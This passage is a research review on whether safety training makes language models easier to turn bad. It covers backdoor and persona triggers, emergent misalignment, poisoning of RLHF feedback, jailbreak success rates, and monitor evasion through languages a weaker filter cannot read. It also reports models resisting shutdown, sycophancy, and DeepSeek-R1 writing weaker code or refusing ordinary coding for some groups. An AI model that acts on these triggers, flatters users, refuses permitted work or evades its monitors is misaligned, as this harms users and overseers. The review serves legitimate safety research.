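Restrictions on one subject might also affect a model's work on another. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words changed the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The cybersecurity company used 50 coding tasks and 121 combinations of added phrases giving details irrelevant to the coding, such as the type of organisation and its location. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and ran the downloaded model directly to exclude any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

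Without trigger words, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same baseline test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%.

That figure is less striking in a study with so many combinations. If each of the two rates comes from 250 independent replies, chance alone would produce an increase this large in one or two of 120 comparisons. The wider pattern in CrowdStrike's results is better evidence, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. The language model that judged the code's security correctly classified 91% of 85 human-scored replies. Sensitive names in the code could have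 influenced its judgments too.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, it planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

The cause of the less secure code is much less certain. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with something negative, and that this affected its coding. But R1 could have learned such associations from its pretraining text. A smaller Llama model trained on R1's replies often showed even stronger effects, so the pattern can apparently be passed on through the replies, but this doesn't explain how R1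 acquired it. Running the same prompts on R1's base model would help distinguish the two explanations.

Even if political training is the cause, the result is not a jailbreak, because the user asks for ordinary code and gets a worse version. To exploit the effect, an attacker would have to insert the sensitive words into someone else's prompt, and anyone able to do that could tamper with the code more directly.

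## Training experiments: can teaching good behaviour also teach its opposite?

To test the Waluigi effect directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to be polite, say, give a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated text, and leave a third alone. They would then measure how hard it is to make each copy rude, for example by counting attempts or words of prompting. If the effect is real, the polite copy should be the easiest to make rude.

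No published study seems to have run exactly this test. Arora and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 is similar, but the tuning taught helpfulness as well as safety. Other experiments control the training more tightly, but each lacks part of the test.

### A good character with a bad past

Betley and colleagues came close to showing that teaching good behaviour can also teach its opposite in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where he protects people. In the first film, from 1984, the same character is a killer. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, although its training had included only the good ones.

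A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. Someone usually plants one by putting both the trigger and the behaviour into the training data. Betley and colleagues call their backdoor inductive because the model inferred both from what it had already learned about the films.

The result fits Nardo's argument that once a character is in place, reversing it takes little extra information, since here a date was enough. But the pretraining text had already linked the good Terminator to the bad one, and most good characters have no famous evil version. AI assistants may be an exception, because fiction has plenty of helpful machines that turn on people. The experiment also shows that a date can trigger the reversal, but it doesn't measure how much less prompting the model needed because of the training. An ordinary model could presumably play the 1984 Terminator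 too if a prompt named the character.

The same paper showed that training a model on harmless facts can make it adopt a bad character. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions about personal matters, such as favourite composers, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt included that instruction. When it was included, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. Owain Evans, who leads the research group behind this work, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that a similar method also made models adopt the characters of US presidents, including obscure ones. These experiments did not try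 to teach the model to be good, so they bear on how models pick up characters from training, not on whether teaching good behaviour also teaches its opposite.

### How quickly good training comes undone

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of good training, which the Terminator experiment did not do. They trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, which were safe replies in one test and positive film reviews in the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The copies with more good training started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The researchers call this rebound.

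This result matches the Waluigi effect's prediction, with effort measured by fine-tuning instead of prompting. The faster decline is not very surprising, because a model that starts higher has further to fall. Ending up worse is more interesting, but every copy had some good training, and none had an equal amount of neutral training for comparison. Training on ten thousand positive reviews teaches a model to write reviews as well as to be positive, which may help it learn to write negative ones more quickly.

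Ji and colleagues explain the fragility of safety training by comparing datasets to springs joined end to end:

force ∝ size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it

Further training disturbs a model's fit to a smaller dataset more than its fit to a larger one. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data is disturbed roughly 1,000 times as much. Taken literally, this means that a larger safety dataset should make good behaviour harder to undo, yet the copies with more good training lost it faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that deeper alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state, which creates a stronger pull back. That would explain a fast return to the base model's behaviour, but not why a model would overshoot it.

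*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives some support to Nardo's idea that rules evoke their own violations. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code wrapped in warnings not to use it. On new tasks, 76.7% of this model's outputs contained insecure code, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. Every output from the model trained with warnings also reproduced the warning format, so it had learned that bad code follows a warning.

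All these percentages are whole multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 outputs. That would be too few to tell 76.7% from 83.3%, but enough to show that the warnings did not keep the model from learning the code. The result suggests a risk in training models on bad examples labelled as bad. Ordinary safety training is different because it mostly teaches a model to produce the refusal, not the harmful text.

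*Open Character Training* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. It trains a persona into a model using written principles, and the resulting characters generally resisted prompts to break character better than those produced by other methods. Characters set only by a system prompt broke especially easily, often reverting to a generic helpful assistant. However, the test measured whether the trained traits survived, not how hard it was to bring out their opposites.

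### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly in other areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and lying about facts in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

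Two controls helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same tasks did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

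Evans gave Qureshi an explanation along these lines. An assistant who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else is a strange character that hardly appears in pretraining text. A generally bad character is much more common, so it is the more probable explanation of the training data. This is close to Nardo's picture of a mixture of characters, except that bad examples shift the weight given to each character.

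OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after bad training, and then the ten that best controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the versions that had undergone the bad training. Some reasoning models trained to give incorrect answers named a character such as a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

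Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models back to a sample of one million web documents. The documents that activated these features most contained stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Models seem to learn the villain persona in pretraining, and the dialogue format seems to attach it to the assistant.

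In all these experiments, bad training generalises. They show that a trained model can easily be shifted to an opposite character, but they do not show that safety training created that character. OpenAI's comparisons suggest that it did not. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers, prior safety training made little difference to how misaligned the model became. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, a version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

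It is less clear whether emergent misalignment simply returns a model to its pretrained state, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question. On the two larger question sets, the correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The pretrained model therefore has some influence, but the narrow training data evidently matter as well.

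In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters a model relies on most to write harmful replies and set them to zero. Removing about 0.001% of all parameters or fewer sharply reduced harmful replies under several jailbreaks and left most general abilities largely intact. This worked much better on safety-trained models than on their pretrained versions, so safety training seems to separate the ability to write harmful replies from general abilities. In OLMo 3 7B, this separation appeared gradually over the stages of training, but it did not survive the removal of refusal until the stage that taught the model to prefer good replies over bad ones.

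West and Aydin's paradox predicts this kind of separation. However, Orgad and colleagues used the separation to make models safer, and their experiment does not test whether it also makes harmful replies easier to elicit. The separation also does not explain emergent misalignment, because removing these parameters did not prevent the misalignment. Preventing it required removing a different small set of parameters.

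### More good data and the same trigger

OpenAI reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of repair by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for a code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from a GPT-4o that had not been trained on the insecure code.

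When the researchers increased the amount of good training and kept the trigger the same, the trigger worked less often. For the Waluigi effect, this trend matters more than the bad behaviour that remained. It is the opposite of rebound, although Ji and colleagues measured resistance to retraining, not to a prompt. The model had also learned the bad behaviour before the good training, so the experiment shows that good training failed to remove all of it, not that good training created it.

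Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid the problem more thoroughly. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% under the code-like format. In another experiment, a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes answered normally unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

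Stopping training sooner may avoid some of this misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In its main example, a model trained for 8 steps had learned to write insecure code but was still aligned outside that task, while one trained for 40 steps was no longer aligned outside it.

### Unwanted lessons from human feedback

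Older evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used questions written by language models to test models with different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views and a greater desire not to be shut down. Nardo took related findings as a sign that the training was producing hidden bad characters.

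That reading now looks doubtful. Strong political views are not the opposite of anything the raters were asked to reward, and a model may object to being shut down because it has learned that its job is to help. Later research suggested a simpler cause for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one. Rewarding such replies teaches a model to flatter, so there is no need to assume a hidden character. OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable.

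Feedback can also open a new route to jailbreaking if somebody tampers with it. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a malicious rater could teach the reward model to prefer harmful replies whenever a secret trigger appeared in a request. Reinforcement learning then passed this preference to the language model, so anyone who knew the trigger could add it to almost any harmful request. The attack relies on the developer trusting its raters, and it was hard to carry out because the attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the feedback for the backdoor to survive both stages of training.

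This route would not exist without the training, but it comes from dishonest data rather than from the model's good values. A developer can close it by vetting the feedback, without making the model less ethical.

### Evoking a bad trait to prevent it

Some methods evoke a bad trait during training so that the model does not acquire it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait, or makes it seem acceptable, while the model learns from flawed data. Preventative steering instead adds the trait's direction to the model's activations. Developers remove the instruction or direction before using the model. Lee and colleagues' theorem also supported eliciting Waluigi to suppress it, but these methods work differently.

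The usual account of inoculation is that the instruction explains the bad behaviour away. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) formalises this. In simplified form, the pressure to learn a kind of reply is

log(its share of the training data / its probability under the training prompt)

Suppose 80% of the training replies are malicious and the model would normally write such a reply 1% of the time. Training then has to make malicious replies 80 times more likely, a pressure of 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 80). If an instruction to be malicious raises the initial probability to 40%, training only has to double it, and the pressure falls to 0.7. Training then pushes the model less towards becoming malicious in general.

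In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5 7B on "evil" replies. A judge model scored the trained model from 0 to 100 on how evil it was. The push in the table is how strongly training moves the model's activations towards evil at the start. A negative value means training moves them away from evil.

| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
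|---|---|---|---|
| Score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Score after intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Push towards evil | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Prediction error on evil replies | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |

Inoculation reduced the prediction error, as the explaining-away account requires, but steering at this strength increased it. The added direction makes the model more evil than the training data, so training reduces the trait to compensate, and the model is left with less of it when the researchers remove the direction. Steering also removed much of the trait from models that already had it, while inoculation removed only a modest amount.

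The push is only part of the explanation. Reversing it throughout training on evil data cut the score from 90.0 to 0.5, so its direction matters. But cancelling it altogether left the score at 89.6, and inoculation still worked when the researchers cancelled the push. At the strengths in the table, both defences also roughly halved how well the model learned a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, from the same data.

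These results count against a simple version of the Waluigi effect, in which evoking a character during training necessarily makes the model more likely to adopt it later. They also offer some evidence against the idea that the model merely learns to limit the bad behaviour to times when the instruction is present. If that were the explanation, random or neutral instructions would work just as well, but they left about 95% of the trait in place.

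Dubiński and colleagues found more reason for that suspicion when they inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with a short instruction about role-play. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while uninoculated models did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The protective measure had made one input far more effective at producing the bad persona, which is a new route in the strict sense. But the harm rose much less. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with the instruction and 6% without it, compared with 11% for uninoculated models.

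Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, which looks like the Waluigi effect, but some instructions that merely shared a few words with the original brought it back too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an invented token. Negating the instruction that contained the token often still produced bad behaviour, so the model was responding more to the token than to the sentence's meaning. Shared wording may not fully explain these results. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculation, and that this similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did.

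The size of the problem depends heavily on the details of training. The same harmless role-play instruction produced the Hitler persona in none of one inoculated model's replies and 90% of another's. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back. The source of the training replies also mattered. In a test with false trivia answers, the original instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's replies, but 11.6% when it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own replies, instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Anthropic's use of inoculation in reinforcement learning is probably closer to this case, because the model learns from replies it wrote itself.

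## Before-and-after measurements: does safety training raise or lower overall resistance?

Researchers who attack the same model before and after safety training mostly find that the training makes the model harder to jailbreak overall. Average success rates often fall by more than half, though the drop is much smaller for an attacker who can keep trying. These tests seldom include attacks that rely on the safety training itself, such as Posterior Attack, so they could miss a new way to jailbreak the model that the training created.

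### A base model and its trained version

Biroli tested a base model, Qwen2.5 7B, and its trained version, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, against an attack that makes many copies of a harmful request, each with small random changes, and samples many replies to each copy. The attack relies on the randomness of a model's replies and their sensitivity to small changes in the input. In the main tests, Biroli altered the requests by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the user's words inside the model, which requires access to the weights.

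The analysis borrows a picture from physics, in which each attempt is a particle trying to escape over a barrier. Part of the barrier, b, depends only on the request. The rest varies at random between altered copies of the request, with an average height of h. At the sampling setting used in the main tests, the share of attempts that succeed is

e^(−b) / (1 + h)

If both parts are zero, every attempt succeeds. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of each part across requests, and the correlation between the two parts. The table gives the averages, along with success rates and numbers of attempts calculated from Biroli's fitted values.

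| Measure | Base model | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part of the barrier, b | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Average of the variable part, h | 0.13 | 8.1 |
| Success rate per attempt on a typical request | 49% | 1.2% |
| Average attempts needed for a typical request | 2 | 81 |
| Average attempts needed for a request one standard deviation harder | 3 | about 470 |

Both parts rose, so the trained model was more likely to refuse in general and less sensitive to the alterations. Requests also differed much more in difficulty after training.

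This comparison is fair because the two models received the same amount of noise. Biroli's figures for other families can't be ranked in the same way, because Biroli adjusted the noise for those models until roughly 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded on a typical request, which removes most of the difference a ranking would measure. The barrier also depends on the strength of the attack. On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, it roughly halved between the weakest and strongest noise tested.

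The automated judge was unreliable, and people confirmed only 14% of its flags on that 3B model. But it flagged the base model's replies at 40 times the rate of the Instruct version's. For the true rates to be equal, a flag on the base model would have to be 40 times less likely to be correct, ignoring any harmful replies the judge missed. That is hard to believe, even if base models produce odd text that confuses judges.

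The Instruct version had also learned to follow instructions, so safety training is only one possible cause of the difference. Because random noise does not exploit anything specific to safety training, the test can show that an existing attack has become less effective but is unlikely to reveal a new one. The noise still worked on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, where each of 400 harmful requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts according to the main judge. When Biroli counted only replies that two judges both flagged, 39 of the 400 never succeeded.

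### Adding safety training to a trained model

A better test of whether *more* training backfires is to give extra safety training to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 100 more steps of safety training, which cut the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 10.7% to 6.7%. They then damaged both versions, for example by storing their numbers at lower precision, a common way to save memory. The harshest compression raised the rate to 25.7% in the original and 14.7% in the version with extra training. The extra training lowered the rate in all six conditions reported, under each of three scoring methods. The score on general ability tests fell from 67.8% to 66.5%. This kind of damage should have exposed the problem if extra training had made the model's refusals more brittle.

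In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks rather than compression. They ran four jailbreak methods on five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, before and after extra safety training. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them to act as assistants.

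The researchers compared two ways of using a model to train itself. In ThinkSafe, the model writes replies to harmful requests while following an instruction to refuse. A filter discards the unsafe replies, and the model then trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. In OPSA, the researchers' own method, the model answers without the instruction while a frozen copy of it reads the same text with the instruction. The model is then trained to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. OPSA therefore corrects the model on replies it would actually write, including those that have already started to go wrong. For harmless requests, the copy is instructed to be helpful.

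The table gives the average success rate across the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | What it relies on | Before | After ThinkSafe | After OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates written by people | Willingness to accept a role or scenario | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| Forced harmful opening | Tendency to continue a reply once begun | 36% | 6% | 1% |
| Persuasive rewording | Responsiveness to reasons | 16% | 6% | 5% |
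| Repeated rewording by another model | Inconsistent refusals | 43% | 22% | 22% |

Both methods lowered the success rate of every attack on every model, across all 40 comparisons. Persuasion worked only about a third as often after the training, even on these models, which reason before they answer. This result is the most relevant to the worry that teaching a model to reason about safety makes it easier to argue with.

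An attacker who picked the best of the four attacks for each model would have succeeded about 50% of the time before the training and 22% or 23% of the time afterwards. A new route would have to work about half the time to bring the success rate back to where it was. The experiment doesn't rule out such a route, because none of the four attacks is designed to exploit the model's judgement of harm.

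The gain is much smaller against an attacker who can try every template. On Qwen3 8B, ThinkSafe cut the average success rate of the human-written templates from 31.5% to 1.4%, but at least one template still worked for 90.6% of the 159 harmful requests, down from 100%. OPSA reduced this share to 61.6%, although its average success rate was only slightly lower than ThinkSafe's, at 0.7%. The share of requests for which some template works is closer than the average to what a determined attacker cares about.

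### Preference training and example training

OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe on forced openings suggests that the kind of safety training matters as well as the amount. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) provides older evidence for this. Among models from 2023 and 2024, it compared those trained on preferences between replies, through reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, with those trained only to imitate example replies.

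The attack uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The researchers measured how much these strings raised the success rate on 25 harmful requests. After 100 search steps, the strings had not raised the rate at all on two preference-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B. They had raised it by at least 40 percentage points on nearly every model trained on examples.

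One of the example-trained models had learned from the replies of Llama 2 7B Chat. It refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but the search overcame its refusals within the first few steps. It had learned to refuse like Llama 2 7B Chat without acquiring that model's resistance to the search. An evaluation that used only plain requests would have missed this weakness.

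It is less clear whether preference training caused the difference. Meade and colleagues also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one on example replies and the other on preferences, and the search broke both equally quickly. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference training to work well. But the larger preference-trained models also had other advantages, and several had been tested extensively by people trying to break them. The results are good evidence that training a model to imitate refusals is not enough, but weaker evidence that training on preferences is what makes models more resistant.

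Fu and colleagues made a closer comparison, since OPSA and ThinkSafe used requests from the same collection. They found that the safety instruction changed the frozen copy's probabilities most over the first ten or so tokens of a reply, so OPSA concentrates its corrections there. This would explain why OPSA did so well against forced openings. It also suggests that OPSA may leave later parts of a reply less protected, the weakness Qi and colleagues found in ordinary safety training.

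The choice of instruction also affected how many harmful replies remained after training. Fu and colleagues measured how often each instruction turned an unsafe reply from the frozen copy into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher rates left fewer harmful replies.

### The costs of stronger defences

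Researchers call the loss of ability that comes with safety training the safety tax. Fu and colleagues measured it on tests of mathematics, science and coding, alongside over-refusal and the rate of harmful replies. They also tested SafeChain, a set of safe example replies written by another model. These averages across the five models are calculated from their results:

| Extra training | Harmful replies | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding score |
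|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

OPSA reduced ability the least and left the fewest harmful replies, while SafeChain did worst on both measures. So although lost ability can make a model look safer, it can't explain these results.

Over-refusal is harder to avoid. On Qwen3 1.7B, OPSA cut harmful replies from 49.2% to 3.9%, but refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from zero to 20.8%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people use the model for. It improves the paper's combined safety score because the score averages three measures of harm with two of over-refusal. Over-refusal can be far higher, as in the comparison of defences against moral dilemmas, where Circuit Breakers refused 93% of the harmless requests in one test.

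Safety training can also lower a model's resistance. SafeChain raised Qwen3 8B's average rate of harmful replies from 27.3% to 34.0%. The rate rose from 35.7% to 49.1% on one set of direct harmful requests and from 5.3% to 19.6% on another, but fell from 41.0% to 33.3% on a set of jailbreak-style requests. Qwen3 8B already refused many direct requests, and learning to imitate another model's replies may have overwritten some of those refusals. This explanation is simpler than the Waluigi effect, which fits the results less naturally. The smaller Qwen models refused less often to begin with, and SafeChain made them safer.

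One defence can do better than another against one attack and worse against a different one. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, forced openings succeeded 8.2% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA, but human-written templates succeeded 10.8% of the time after ThinkSafe and 20.9% after OPSA. The templates had originally succeeded 57.0% of the time, so OPSA made an existing route less effective, though by less than ThinkSafe did, and did not open a new one. OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack, and did worst against repeated rewording by another model.

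Attack success rates mean little without a measure of over-refusal. In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that measures both. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

### Has it become harder to jailbreak deployed models?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has attacked many systems with their developers' cooperation. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak on one leading system, but more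 than seven hours and a new jailbreak on another released six months later.

The jailbreaks extracted information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. For the AI alignment paradox, this suggests that a successful attacker is about as well off as they would have been without the safeguards. However, measuring accuracy could miss a reversal of the model's values, because a reversal would not necessarily make the instructions more accurate.

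Progress was uneven, as some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and requests outside biology often got through much more easily. AISI also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. The weak relationship with capability is some reassurance after *Safety Paradox* found newer models more vulnerable to one particular attack, since the competition covered many attacks. But AISI did not compare resistance with safety judgement.

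In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI found hundreds in two other leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cost less than $300 in usage fees to find, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave.

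FAR.AI used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and did not adapt them in response to refusals. Gleave said this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. An attacker who adapts might find a jailbreak for the weaker models for less than $300, so that figure is an upper limit on the cost. The test shows little about how well the stronger models would resist such an attacker.

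The most recent figures come from the November 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, 100 attempts on Astra would produce at least one success about 76% of the time (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower because some requests are much harder than others, as Biroli found.

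Automation may also make hours of expert work a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI says its earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and helped the companies fix them.

Resistance can also change after release. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI published its favourable result for the model a month later. A single success rate would not show how serious such a jailbreak was. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum,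 an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use.

Jailbreaking the best-defended systems clearly takes more effort than it used to, at least with known techniques. The effort has not risen everywhere, and the measurements don't form a single trend because they use different units, attacks and kinds of harm. The robustness figures in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, don't form one either, because companies choose their own tests.

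### What training achieves and what filters add

Many deployed systems combine the trained model with filters that block harmful requests or replies. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate models that monitor conversations for prohibited content in real time. AISI credits the recent progress to such monitoring, to safety training such as deliberative alignment, and to developers finding and fixing jailbreaks faster, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

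Some of AISI's observations suggest that filters matter a great deal. Its experts needed much longer to jailbreak one model for biological misuse than for other harms, and developers often build filters for a single category of harm. Open-weight models, whose users can switch the filters off, were also much quicker to break than the best-defended closed models. But neither comparison isolates the effect of filters, because developers may also train a model harder to refuse biological requests, and anyone with the weights can also remove the model's own refusals. Chua and colleagues isolated the effect better by adding a filter, Llama Guard 3, without changing the models themselves. The filter made moral-dilemma attacks much less successful on DeepSeek-V3 and somewhat less successful on GPT-4o.

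If a system filters only the model's replies, its overall success rate is

observed rate = share of attempts the model fulfils × share of those replies the filter misses

For example, with invented numbers, an observed jailbreak success rate of 1.4% could come from a model that fulfils 28% of attempts behind a filter that misses 5%, or from a model that fulfils 2% behind a filter that misses 70%. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If an older model fulfils 10% of attempts and its filter misses half, while a newer model fulfils 20% and its filter misses 5%, the observed rate falls from 5% to 1% even though the model itself has become twice as easy to jailbreak. Success rates on deployed systems can therefore fall even if safety training backfires.

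Filters can introduce weaknesses of their own. AISI notes that an attacker might communicate with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. A more capable model could then be easier to attack, even if its values and its judgement of harm hadn't changed.

Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from blocks by the service that provides it. This helps show which part of a system stops requests, but if a filter blocks a request before the model reads it, nobody learns how the model would have answered.

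To measure the net effect of safety training on a leading commercial model, researchers would need a version with the same abilities but no safety training, and no developer has released one. The AI Safety Newsletter describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only trusted organisations can use, as the version of Fable 5 without safeguards. Mythos may still have had safety training, since a model can lack safeguards such as filters and still have learned to refuse or to act on stated values. Developers could run the comparison by saving a copy of a model before safety training, switching off the filters and attacking both versions in the same way.
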